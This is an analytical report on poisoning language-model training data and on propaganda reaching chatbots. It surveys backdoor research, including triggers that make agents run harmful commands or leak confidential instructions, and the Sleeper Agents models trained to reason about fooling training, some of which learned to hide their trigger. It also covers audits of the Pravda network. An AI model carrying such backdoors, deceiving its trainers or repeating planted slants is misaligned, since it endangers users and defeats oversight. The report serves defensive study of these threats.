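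The team didn't test whether the planted behaviour would survive realistic post-training. They tried a small imitation of it on the language-switching models, which removed most of the effect. But that step taught the models to answer German questions in English, directly countering the planted behaviour. A developer who didn't know what an attacker had planted couldn't target it so directly.

Anthropic argues that publishing the result helped defenders more than attackers, because an attacker has to choose the text first and a defender can inspect the data and the model afterwards. This applies to developers, but not to a defence ministry that receives only the model files. Anthropic also argues that an attacker's main difficulty was always getting text into a training set, not producing enough documents. That argument is persuasive, though it also makes the number 250 less alarming than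 the headlines suggested.

### Replications and contrary results from 2026

A small replication supports the central finding. *TARE* (2026), a paper on removing backdoors, tested a 410-million-parameter model with separately written code and three runs at each dose. With 50 poisoned documents, the behaviour appeared in 60% to 79% of tests on the loosest of three measures. With 250 it appeared every time, and larger doses had no further effect. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) studied fine-tuning across 161 runs and also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered rather than their share of the training data, but no attack with fewer than 750 worked.

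Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found a case where adding clean data made a poisoning attack work. They fine-tuned a small model on 5,000 poisoned examples, and the planted behaviour never appeared. When they added 100,000 clean examples of a similar kind, it appeared in 72% of responses to prompts with the trigger. Their explanation is that poisoned examples alone don't show whether the behaviour goes with the trigger or with the task as a whole, and the clean examples show that it goes with the trigger. A defender who tests a suspicious batch of data by itself could therefore wrongly conclude that it is harmless.

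Their simplified mathematical model also suggests why the number of documents might matter so much in pretraining. When clean data of the right kind is unlimited, the strength of the planted behaviour becomes

strength = *n* ÷ (*n* + *c*)

where *n* is the number of poisoned examples and *c* is a constant that stands for the training process's resistance to linking the behaviour to the trigger. The amount of clean data has dropped out of the formula. Pretraining, where clean text is overwhelmingly abundant, might be close to this case, but Clarke and colleagues tested only fine-tuning and a small image classifier.

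The share of training data that is poisoned still matters for other kinds of harm. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse a model gets at predicting ordinary text as the share of corrupted data, ε, rises. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, increased by roughly *C*ε^*a*, where *C* and *a* depend on the model's size and how long it had trained. An adversary who wanted to make a model worse at everything would need to corrupt a substantial part of its data, and the developer would probably notice.

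The evidence is less clear for slants. Graf and colleagues planted favourable claims about one of two rival entities in the training data of a 65-million-parameter model. Before post-training, the model's preference for that entity rose by 3.0 percentage points when the claims made up 0.001% of the data, 9.5 at 0.01% and 18.6 at 0.1%. The effect grew gradually, without the sharp threshold seen for gibberish. But the number of planted passages rose along with their share, so this comparison can't show which of them matters.

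*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the 250-document study, reports the most important contrary result. The researchers tried to make an agent run a harmful command when a trigger appeared, which is much closer to what would worry a defence user. With 250 poisoned documents, the behaviour never appeared after post-training in models of 600 million, 1.7 billion or 4 billion parameters. With 2,500, it appeared on at most 1.4% of test prompts. With 50,000, the rates were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% respectively. Even these rates are generous, because a prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command. For the 20.8% result, the rate per attempt was 2.2%.

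With 50,000 poisoned documents, success rates differed widely between models, so the results don't fit the idea that an attack needs a constant number of documents. They don't fit a constant share either, because the 600-million-parameter model had the highest share of poisoned data and the lowest success rate. Chance may explain much of this, since each figure comes from a single run. When the team trained the 4-billion-parameter model three times with about ten times as many poisoned documents, the success rate for the same kind of trigger ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%.

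Another difference is that Hu and colleagues tested their models after post-training, while the gibberish test took place before it. A zero in their results could therefore mean that the model never learned the behaviour or that post-training removed it. Buyers of agents can't treat 250 documents as the threshold for danger, but no safe number has been established either.

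## Whether a backdoor survives later training

Developers post-train every commercial model on examples they control. If this training also removed planted behaviour, it would protect developers against poison they never noticed. Researchers have tested this in two ways, by planting a backdoor in a finished model and trying to train it away, and by poisoning the pretraining data and checking what remains after post-training.

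### Sleeper Agents

In January 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published *Sleeper Agents*, which people still cite for the claim that safety training can't remove a backdoor. Hubinger described the experiment in a podcast interview, AXRP's *39 - Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024). The team started with a model from the Claude 2 generation that followed instructions but had not been trained to refuse harmful ones. They fine-tuned it to write secure code when the prompt indicated one year and exploitable code when it indicated the next. In another version, the trigger made the model repeat a hostile phrase instead of answering.

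The experiment was meant to represent two dangers, an outsider who tampers with training data and a model that develops its own goal and behaves well in training to protect it. To imitate the second, the team let some models write out their reasoning before answering, and trained them on examples of reasoning about how to fool the training process. Hubinger considers the models without such reasoning closer to data poisoning.

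The team then applied the safety training of the day. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists three methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers.
- Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the model produces answers and training rewards the ones that people, or a scoring model trained on people's judgements, prefer.
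- Adversarial training, in which trainers look for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train the model against it.

All the coding prompts in the safety training used the safe year, so the trigger never appeared. Hubinger says that about half the people who heard about this design thought that training in one year obviously couldn't affect behaviour in the next, while the other half thought that safety training usually carries over to new situations. The scoring model gave insecure code very low scores, so a model that had fully learned its standards would have stopped writing it.

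Whether the backdoor survived safety training depended mostly on model size. It was very robust in the largest models, with or without written reasoning, while safety training easily removed it from the smallest. Written reasoning made the backdoor harder to remove from the largest models and easier to remove from the smallest. Hubinger guesses that a small model has no capacity to spare for the extra material, so training discards it. Adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the model look safer in tests than it was.

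Hubinger's team planted the backdoor after pretraining, with full control over the fine-tuning. The experiment therefore shows that a backdoor can persist once it is in a model, but not that text on the web could put one there. Hubinger says the team studied the consequences of such a backdoor, not how likely one was.

Backdoors now look less likely to survive later training than they did in 2024. Researchers who repeated the *Sleeper Agents* experiment on two of Meta's open-weight Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, found that survival depended on details that should not matter much, such as which optimiser (the algorithm that turns errors into changes to the weights) they had used to plant the backdoor. Ordinary safety fine-tuning mostly removed the backdoor from one of the 70-billion-parameter versions. The most persistent backdoor was in an 8-billion-parameter version,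 whereas *Sleeper Agents* found that backdoors persisted more in larger models. The researchers concluded that durable backdoors may be harder to create than the original paper suggests.

They also found that a backdoor can stop working and later return. Teaching the models to talk like a pirate, which has nothing to do with safety, stopped the planted behaviour in most versions, but the behaviour returned when the researchers taught a model to talk normally again. In some runs it faded during ordinary safety training and came back as the same training continued. If a supplier tunes a commercial model for a government but tests for a known backdoor before the last round of tuning, the result may not hold for the version the government uses.

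### Poison in the pretraining data

A web attacker has to work through pretraining, the stage that Zhang and colleagues poisoned in their 2024 experiments. They planted four behaviours, each in a separate set of models, by poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data. They then post-trained the models on clean data, first with supervised fine-tuning on helpful and safe conversations, then with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to make the better one more likely.

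Three of the four behaviours outlasted both steps:

- Gibberish in response to a trigger. Some of the models produced it for every prompt that contained the trigger. Without the trigger, their output was as fluent as that of clean models.
- Repeating the user's prompt, which could expose confidential instructions. In models above a billion parameters, the trigger drew out more text than a known hand-written attack drew out of clean models.
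- Favouring one product over a rival, or one false fact over a true one. This is a slant. Poisoned models leaned towards the planted side on questions that had not appeared in training.
- Obeying harmful requests in response to a trigger. This did not survive. Poisoned models were no less safe than clean ones by any consistent measure.

The team called an effect "persistent" if it left any measurable difference from a clean model after post-training. The gibberish result would meet a much stricter definition.

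The failure of the fourth behaviour seems to contradict *Sleeper Agents*, but it is hard to interpret. The trigger still often made answers to harmful requests break down into incoherent text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may not have been capable enough to learn the full pattern. If so, safety training didn't remove the behaviour, because the models had never fully learned it. The team couldn't check this directly. Most of the behaviours only make sense in a conversation, and a freshly pretrained model can't hold one, so the team had no reliable measurement of them from before safety training.

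A year later Souly and colleagues, who ran the 250-document experiment, still called the evidence on persistence inconclusive. Hubinger's team had not planted its backdoors during pretraining. Zhang and colleagues had trained their largest models, which had 7 billion parameters, on too little text for their size (about 14 tokens per parameter, when about 20 is usual).

*Gaperon* (2025) addresses part of the second objection. It describes a family of open French and English models with 1.5 billion, 8 billion and 24 billion parameters, trained on between 2 and 4 trillion tokens, or at least 80 tokens per parameter even for the largest. The developers deliberately included harmless triggers that switch the model's output to French or German, using data from the UK AI Security Institute. At the end of pretraining, the triggers worked about 90% of the time in the smallest model, 98% to 99% in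 the middle one and 99% in the largest. Each poisoned passage had appeared only once in training, among trillions of tokens of other text.

So a simple backdoor can survive a realistic length of pretraining. The rates rose with model size, but this is weak evidence about the effect of size because the makers gave the three models different doses of poisoned data. The report gives rates for pretraining only, with no figures on whether the triggers still work in the makers' instruction-tuned versions.

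Because the planted triggers are public, other researchers can use these models to study backdoor removal. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) used them and also planted eight backdoors in Qwen and Llama models. The researchers trained each model to ignore one known trigger, and trained other copies on clean text alone to see how much the backdoors would fade anyway. Removing one backdoor could also weaken others, including those from Gaperon's original pretraining. This gives developers some hope of weakening a backdoor they haven't found, though not necessarily of removing it. The Qwen and Llama backdoors also came from heavily poisoned extra training, in which each one took up 1% of the examples.

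### Into a working agent

Gibberish and changes of language are easy to measure but would not do much harm in a defence system, whereas the harmful commands that Hu and colleagues planted in agents could do far more. For their main experiment, they trained models of 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on the same 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% was poisoned. The poisoned portion amounted to roughly half a million documents, far more than the 250 in Souly and colleagues' experiment.

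The team then used three stages of training, all on clean data, to turn each model into an agent that acts by typing commands. The first stage was supervised fine-tuning on instructions, reasoning, tool use and safety. The second was DPO, and the third was reinforcement learning on command-line tasks whose results a program could check. The team trained three models for each combination of size and trigger.

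The team tested two kinds of trigger. One was an unusual string that would never turn up by chance, so an attacker would have to get it into something the agent reads. The other was ordinary-looking text that could appear naturally in a user's request. The table shows the success rates at the end of all training, both per attempt and by the team's headline measure, which counts at least one success in 32 attempts.

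| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary text, any of 32 attempts | Ordinary text, per attempt | Unusual string, any of 32 attempts | Unusual string, per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues defend the headline measure by arguing that a deployed agent would meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That argument is reasonable for a widely used agent, but the measure overstates the danger of a single encounter. The choice of measure hardly matters for the ordinary-text trigger at 4 billion parameters, because a backdoor that works on half of all attempts is alarming either way.

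For the unusual string, it matters a great deal. If every prompt were equally likely to set off the backdoor, with a chance *p* per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts would be

1 − (1 − *p*)^32

With *p* at 1.8%, this comes to about 44%. The measured figure was 10.5%, so the successes must have been concentrated in a minority of prompts, or in one or two of the three models, and most prompts never triggered the backdoor. A tester who repeated a few prompts many times could easily miss it, and would do better to try many different prompts.

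Perhaps the most useful finding for a developer is that the backdoor became much more effective after supervised fine-tuning. A developer who tested only the pretrained model could have concluded that it was safe. At the end of pretraining, the ordinary-text trigger worked on an average of 30.2% of prompts in the 4-billion-parameter models, but one model was at 85.0% and the others were much lower, including one at 1.3%. After supervised fine-tuning the average was 92.0%, and it barely changed after DPO (91.3%) and reinforcement learning (92.7%). Hu and colleagues' explanation is that a freshly pretrained model has not yet learned the format in which an agent acts, and that clean fine-tuning taught the models this format, which allowed the backdoor to work.

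A buyer's acceptance tests wouldn't have revealed the backdoor either, because they normally measure whether a product does its job, and the poisoned agents did theirs about as well as the clean one. On standard tests after pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%. After post-training, the poisoned models chose the right opening command in 67.2% of test tasks, against 64.6% for the clean one, and never produced the harmful command. On a second set of prompts without the trigger, they produced it in at most 0.06% of attempts. Clean models never produced it, with or without the trigger.

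Results varied widely between training runs, especially at the middle size. For the ordinary-text trigger, three models with 1.7 billion parameters that differed only in the random element of training had final rates from 24.4% to 83.5%. At 4 billion parameters, the rates ranged only from 87.9% to 96.7%.

Hu and colleagues also tried lower doses, with one model for each combination of dose, size and trigger. For the unusual string at 4 billion parameters, the success rate fell from 20.0% at the full dose to 1.4% at a dose of 0.0005%, where 0.07% of individual attempts succeeded. A dose twenty times as large gave a lower rate, 0.8%, but the difference is almost certainly due to chance. The same tasks without the trigger produced no successes, which suggests that a trace of the backdoor remained.

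The 93% figure is for the other trigger, so these results do not show a fall from 93% to 1.4%. For ordinary text at 4 billion parameters, the only low dose the team tried was 250 documents, which produced no successes. The effect disappears at some unknown point between half a million documents and 250.

The behaviour was also a single fixed command. Hu and colleagues don't claim that a model could learn to adapt its actions to the system it is on, or to slip subtle flaws into code, as the model in *Sleeper Agents* did. The command had to contact an outside server, so a properly isolated military network should have blocked it. For agents in general, the team recommends checking commands before they run, giving agents as few permissions as possible and asking a person to confirm risky actions. These precautions don't require knowing the trigger, so they are practical for a buyer who can't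 inspect the training data.

### A preference that faded

Graf and colleagues planted their claims about rival companies in models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Each model was given claims about one of three pairs of rivals. The team scored each model by how often it gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring the promoted company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. A model with no preference would score about 50%.

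All the models then went through supervised fine-tuning on clean conversations and safety examples. The table shows how far the planted claims, at 0.1% of the training data, had shifted the score compared with a clean model of the same size.

| Model size (parameters) | Shift before fine-tuning (points) | Shift after fine-tuning (points) | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
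| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

Before fine-tuning, the models were all about equally slanted. Afterwards, the larger ones kept much less of the slant. The largest model kept more than the next largest, but with only 20 test items for each pair of companies, a difference of a point or two means little. The same general decline with model size appeared for all three versions of the planted text.

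Fine-tuning also removed almost all of what an attacker would gain by planting more text. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, raising the planted share a hundredfold, from 0.001% to 0.1%, increased the shift from 11.2 to 19.0 points before fine-tuning, but only from 2.3 to 2.6 points afterward.

Graf and colleagues didn't test whether the slant was gone or only suppressed. The pirate experiment gives some reason to suspect suppression, though it concerned a backdoor in a much larger model. A government that tunes such a model further on its own documents should therefore repeat any test for slant afterwards.

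### Why the two studies disagree on scale

Hu and colleagues found that the planted behaviour was stronger in larger models, and they expect the largest commercial models to be at least as vulnerable. Graf and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. Several differences between the experiments could explain the conflict, some more convincingly than others.

The obvious possible explanation is the kind of behaviour planted. Clean post-training contains no triggers, so nothing in it pushes the model to respond to them differently. A slant appears in ordinary answers, which are what post-training adjusts. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through later training, which would help a backdoor more than a slant. But the kind of behaviour can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang and colleagues planted the same kind of product preference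 as Graf and colleagues did, and it survived both fine-tuning and DPO in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

The amount of training text may matter as much as model size. Hu and colleagues trained every model on 100 billion tokens, which is about 167 tokens per parameter for the smallest and 25 for the largest. The largest model had the most capacity but also the shortest training for its size, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Graf and colleagues used about 40 tokens per parameter for every model, so their largest was trained on 20 times as much text and poison as their smallest. Hu and colleagues also did runs with 50,000 poisoned documents in which the amount of text scaled with model size, and the result for the middle size was far above those for the other two. These single runs don't settle the matter, but they make the main trend look less secure.

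The model sizes in the two studies barely overlap, either. Most of the decline in persistence that Graf and colleagues found was below 709 million parameters, and Hu and colleagues' smallest model had 600 million. Persistence could fall with size among very small models and rise again among larger ones, in which case both results would be correct.

The counting method does not explain the disagreement. Counting a success in any of 32 attempts inflates Hu and colleagues' rates, but the rates per attempt rise even more steeply with size, from 0.7% to 50.9% for the ordinary-text trigger. A subtler difference is that Graf and colleagues could compare a slant before and after fine-tuning and calculate how much was left. In most models, Hu and colleagues' backdoor hardly showed before fine-tuning, so their figures measure the strength of the final behaviour, which depends on both how well the model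 learned the backdoor and how well the backdoor survived.

Separating how readily models learn a backdoor from whether it survives later training removes some of the conflict. There is fairly good evidence that larger models learn planted behaviour more readily. At the lowest dose, Graf and colleagues' largest model shifted by 11.2 points before fine-tuning and their smallest by only 3.0. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024), which studied poison added during fine-tuning, also found that larger models learned harmful behaviour faster on average, although Google's Gemma 2 family probably showed the opposite trend.

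The evidence that larger models better retain what they have learned is much more mixed. *Sleeper Agents* found that they do, the later experiments on Llama found no such pattern, and Graf and colleagues found the opposite. Zhang and colleagues come closest to a fair comparison, since they tested backdoors and a slant at the same model sizes and with the same post-training. Only the prompt-repeating backdoor became clearly stronger with size. They found no size-related pattern in the other behaviours.

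### The gap to commercial models

Hu and colleagues extrapolate their prediction about commercial models from three model sizes, the largest less than seven times the smallest, to models that are orders of magnitude larger. Extrapolating from Graf and colleagues' table instead would lead to the prediction that a slant almost disappears in a large model, but that prediction would be no better supported.

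The published experiments differ from leading developers' training in method as well as size. Many developers now add a phase between pretraining and post-training that gives extra weight to high-quality text, and Hu and colleagues say that nobody knows how this affects poisoning. Leading developers also do far more reinforcement learning than Hu and colleagues, who used 200 tasks, or Graf and colleagues, who did none. Government versions may then get further tuning that no published experiment has imitated. Extra clean training might wear a backdoor away, as it slowly did in Souly and colleagues' language-switching tests, or leave it intact, as the later stages did in Hu and colleagues' agents.

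Both teams also added the poison directly to the training data and chose its share. A dose of 0.1% would be a very large amount of text in a commercial training set, and at much lower doses the agent backdoor nearly disappeared. The experiments show what can happen to a model trained on that much poison, but not how likely a commercial model is to take it in.

A developer could test for itself whether a backdoor survives its training. Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2024 that developers put harmless backdoors into their large pretraining runs, at several doses, and test them at the end of all training. Gaperon's makers have shown that it is feasible to plant such backdoors in a run of trillions of tokens. A government customer could ask its supplier for the test results, and these would reveal nothing confidential about the training data. The results would cover only the behaviours the supplier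 chose to plant, but they would come from a full-sized model and from the post-training that the customer relies on.

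## The Pravda network and AI chatbots

Researchers planted the poison in those experiments. The most often cited case outside the laboratory is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in dozens of languages. Viginum, a French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, identified the network in February 2024 and later traced it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea, according to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). The sites publish nothing original. They use software to copy and translate items from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels.

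### The network's size and its audience

The figure usually quoted for the network's output, 3.6 million articles in 2024, is an estimate based on a 48-hour sample from early 2025. The American Sunlight Project, an American non-profit, counted the articles published by ten of the network's 97 sites for *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025). The average was 213 articles per site, or roughly 20,000 for the whole network every two days and more than 3.6 million a year. One Serbian-language site produced over half of the articles in the sample, so a different ten sites could have given a very different total. The American Sunlight Project thinks its estimate is too low because the sample missed some of the busiest sites, including one aimed at the United States that published 3,474 articles in 48 hours.

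NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, presented this yearly rate as the total for 2024. It also wrote that the articles "are now incorporated in the outputs of Western AI systems", which nobody had measured. The network has grown since. *Claude’s Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026), another NewsGuard report, gives nearly 300 active sites and 6.3 million articles for 2025. Many of the articles are copies of each other, and curation normally removes duplicates, so the number of articles is a poor measure of how much text could reach a training set.

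Hardly anyone reads the sites. The one aimed at the United States had 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average. Half of the network's Telegram channels had eight subscribers or fewer. The sites have no search function, and scrolling often fails. The American Sunlight Project concluded that the most likely intended audience was software, such as the crawlers that gather text for search engines and large language models (LLMs). It introduced the term "LLM grooming" for publishing material to make AI systems more likely to repeat a narrative or worldview. People now use the term both for data poisoning and for placing pages where a chatbot will find them when it looks something up.

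The evidence for that intention is circumstantial. The American Sunlight Project offers two other explanations, which could also be true at the same time: the network may be trying to saturate the internet, or to make claims more believable by having people see them in several places. It treats the network's creation in February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release, as a clue. But a footnote in the same report dates the network to early 2022, and NewsGuard dates it to April 2022, both before ChatGPT was released.

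NewsGuard also quotes John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, telling a meeting there in January 2025 that "we can actually change worldwide AI". The network has spread Dougan's fabricated stories, but his remark is a boast and doesn't establish what the network's owners want. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence, partly to justify their budgets.

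### What the audits found

In its March 2025 report, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It put each claim to each chatbot in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone trying to produce disinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the claim, 48.22% debunked it and 18.22% did neither. Only 56 answers linked to a false Pravda story, and some of those were debunking it. So at least 95 of the roughly 151 answers that repeated a claim did not link to a false Pravda story.

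Alyukov and colleagues, at universities in Britain and Switzerland, found much lower rates the following month. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, and got 416 answers. Of these, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. In 1%, the chatbot used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

They blame "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. Their three questions about well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, produced no Pravda citations in 96 answers. Five questions taken from NewsGuard produced 14 citations in 160 answers, and five about obscure claims that closely matched Pravda stories produced 20 in another 160. They argue that if grooming had worked, the citations would have appeared across all kinds of question.

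This is good evidence that a chatbot cites Pravda when it finds little else. It is weaker evidence against manipulation, because inventing an event also creates a data void. No reliable outlet will cover the event until a fact-checker notices the story. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target such gaps, but they doubt that Pravda does, since it republishes pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. That is a reasonable argument about intent, but indiscriminate publishing can still fill gaps unintentionally.

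Later audits also gave mixed results. *Talking points*, an Institute for Strategic Dialogue investigation (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), examined 300 answers from four chatbots in five languages. About 18% cited sources attributed to the Russian state, but only two links led to the Pravda network. The language of the question made little difference.

Marchl and colleagues tested the free version of Anthropic's Claude in April 2026 on ten false pro-Kremlin claims. Claude had done better than the other chatbots in NewsGuard's seven previous audits. This time it repeated the false claims in three of 20 answers to ordinary questions (15%) and two of ten answers to malicious ones (20%), citing three Pravda sites and the Russian state broadcaster RT. With so few answers, the results are more a reason to test again than proof of a decline.

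The most recent audit, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), is more reassuring. In July 2026, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions about Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods to six chatbots, which debunked the claims about three quarters of the time. Claims went unchallenged less often in the chatbots' answers than on the first page of ordinary search results, although the AI summaries above search results did worse than the plain links. Overall, AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as the search engines did. A government office that replaced web searches with one of these chatbots would therefore not obviously be worse off.

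### Why the rates differ

The wording of a question has a large effect on chatbots' answers. In the Maristany de las Casas audit, Russian state sources appeared in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% for biased questions and 24% for malicious ones. A third of NewsGuard's 2025 prompts were malicious, whereas Alyukov and colleagues asked only yes-or-no questions and NPR used no malicious prompts. When NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", six of ten chatbots repeated the false story. When Alyukov and colleagues asked whether Zelensky had banned Truth Social, none of the 32 answers cited Pravda, according to their appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025). The two tests also took place at different times and measured different things, so wording may not explain the whole gap.

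The audits also count different things. NewsGuard scored an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim, even with a warning to be cautious. Alyukov and colleagues checked whether the chatbot confirmed the claim, and they accuse NewsGuard of confusing claims that chatbots repeated with claims they flagged as disinformation. NewsGuard's published rules count an outright refutation as a debunk, so the criticism seems fair only for answers that neither endorse the claim nor refute it outright. Maristany de las Casas counted citations, so an answer that cited RT only to report Moscow's position would add to the total.

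Answers can be hard to score, as an example from NPR shows. When asked about a claim that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally, Meta AI attributed the story to a French magazine that had never published it. Six paragraphs later, it added that it could find no official confirmation. NPR did not count this as debunking the claim. Google objected that many answers scored as failures gave useful context and links.

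Access to live search matters too, though nobody has isolated its effect. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that the share of false answers in NewsGuard's general audits doubled between August 2024 and August 2025. Over that year, developers gave chatbots web access and made them decline fewer questions. Either change could have raised the rate, the second because a chatbot can't repeat a false claim when it declines to answer.

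In NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), eleven chatbots repeated false claims on a range of news topics more than 28% of the time. The 33% rate for Pravda's claims from 2025 may therefore mostly reflect how chatbots handle recent falsehoods in general.

### Looked up or learned

An answer that cites a Pravda page shows that the chatbot retrieved the page, but not that the developer trained the model on it. Often the dates make training very unlikely. One chatbot in the NewsGuard audit cited a Pravda article of 20 February 2025, and NewsGuard published its results on 6 March. No developer could plausibly have collected the article, trained a model on it and released that model in two weeks. In the NPR audit, all the claims had first appeared within the previous eight months, and every chatbot had web access.

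A lack of citations can also be misleading, because a model can repeat something from its training without citing a source. In the university study, Gemini supported false claims more often than any other chatbot, in 13.5% of its answers, but never cited a Pravda site. Its errors could have come from other web pages, training or guesswork, and the study can't show which. Similarly, the lack of Pravda citations on well-known topics doesn't rule out an effect from training.

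None of these audits compared answers with search on and off. A better test would turn search off and ask only about claims that were online before the model's training data ends. Even then, it would be hard to attribute an answer to Pravda, because nearly everything on its sites also appears elsewhere. Its translation errors might help identify it as the source. The American Sunlight Project noticed that sites across the network write BRICS, the group of emerging economies, as "BRIKS", an error from machine translation of Russian. Other machine translations could contain the same error, so the strongest evidence would come from comparing two models trained on the same data with and without the Pravda pages, which outsiders can't do for a commercial model.

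*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), reports that Common Crawl held about 40,000 pages from the Pravda network's English-language site by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. Each Common Crawl release has roughly two billion items, so even if one release contained all these pages, they would make up only 0.002% of it before any filtering.

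DFRLab then tested whether a model had memorised propaganda. It gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model without post-training, the opening of a known article and let it continue. The model reproduced a 2023 RT article about supposed American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine almost word for word. Common Crawl had saved that article at least 17 times. The close match is convincing evidence that the model was trained on RT's text or copies of it. But the model's training data ends in December 2023, before the Pravda network published most of its articles, so the test could not cover the network.

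A model can recite a false story and still reject it when someone asks whether it is true. DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce anything from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian campaign, although Common Crawl had saved nearly 10,000 of that site's pages. DFRLab takes this as a sign that those pages never reached the model, but the failed test doesn't prove it, because a model may have learned from text that it can't recite.

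DFRLab nevertheless says that training data "has already been compromised", and cites the 250-document experiment to show how little text is needed. But that experiment planted a backdoor that made models produce gibberish, and didn't test how much text it would take to slant their answers. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published evidence that Pravda text changed what a commercial model learned. A 2026 study in *Nature* did link state control of the media to slanted answers, mainly about China.

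A defence model on a network with no internet connection can't look up a Pravda page, so the audit rates don't apply to it. The audits also did not measure slants that models pick up in training.

### What governments and developers have done

European governments have mostly issued warnings. Viginum concluded that the network meets France's criteria for foreign digital interference. A Romanian defence ministry site, InfoRadar (2025), warned that the network aims to get its articles to the top of search results and manipulate language models. EUvsDisinfo, a project of the EU's diplomatic service, calls Russia's attempts to put disinformation into AI systems a major global security threat. The EU has banned several Russian state outlets, but Maristany de las Casas says the European Commission still needs to clarify how those sanctions apply when a chatbot cites a banned outlet.

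Developers have mainly changed what their chatbots look up or display. The Decoder reported that Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites in March 2025 but then cited the network's posts on VK, a Russian social network. The fix may have been incomplete even for the websites, because Alyukov and colleagues recorded 28 Copilot answers citing them on 22 April. After NPR shared its failed queries in 2026, Microsoft's search engine stopped producing AI summaries for them, and Google said it had updated some of its answers. Meta told NPR, without giving details, that its protections begin with filtering training data. Anthropic said it designs Claude to note when claims are disputed. In *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026), the Latvian company Tilde, a smaller developer, describes removing blocklisted propaganda sites from its training data.

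Blocking sites is worth doing, since it takes little effort and works for both retrieval and training, but it misses a lot of material. The network keeps adding domains, and its material remains available from the original sources. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found Wikipedia articles that cited Pravda pages, so the network's claims can enter a source that most developers trust. In *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators judged 2,183 search results in nine languages, collected in January 2024 with queries about pro-Kremlin narratives. They found that 18% supported the narrative in question. A blocklist of known propaganda sites missed most of these results, because much of the supporting text was on mainstream sites that no blocklist includes.

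## State media in training data: the 2026 Nature study

The Pravda audits couldn't show whether propaganda had changed what a commercial model learned in training. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature* in May, comes closer to showing this, though for a different kind of text, news that a government controls at home. The first five of its six studies are mainly about China, and the sixth compares 37 other countries.

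### From the state press into a model

The first study looked for Chinese state text in CulturaX, a public training set made from web crawls, which holds 189.5 million Chinese documents. The team compared these documents with two collections: news articles scripted by China's Publicity Department, and articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, the Communist Party's official study app. The companion page *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?* explains the matching. Software broke each text into every run of five consecutive words and calculated

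similarity = (*a* · *b*) ÷ (|*a*| × |*b*|)

where *a* and *b* list how often each run occurs in the two texts. Texts with no run in common score 0 and identical texts score 1. The team counted 0.2 or more as a match. For two texts of equal length that never repeat themselves, this means that they share one run in five. So much overlap is unlikely to be chance, but a critical article that quoted an official statement at length could also match.

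About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX. Chinese Wikipedia pages make up about 0.04%, so the matching documents outnumber them 41 to 1. Of the documents that mentioned the party's plenums (meetings of its Central Committee), 24% matched.

Only about 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, according to UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say by Shaping the Web They Learn From*. The rest were on other sites, where people and software had reposted the text. A developer who blocked every known government and news site would still collect about 88% of the matching documents.

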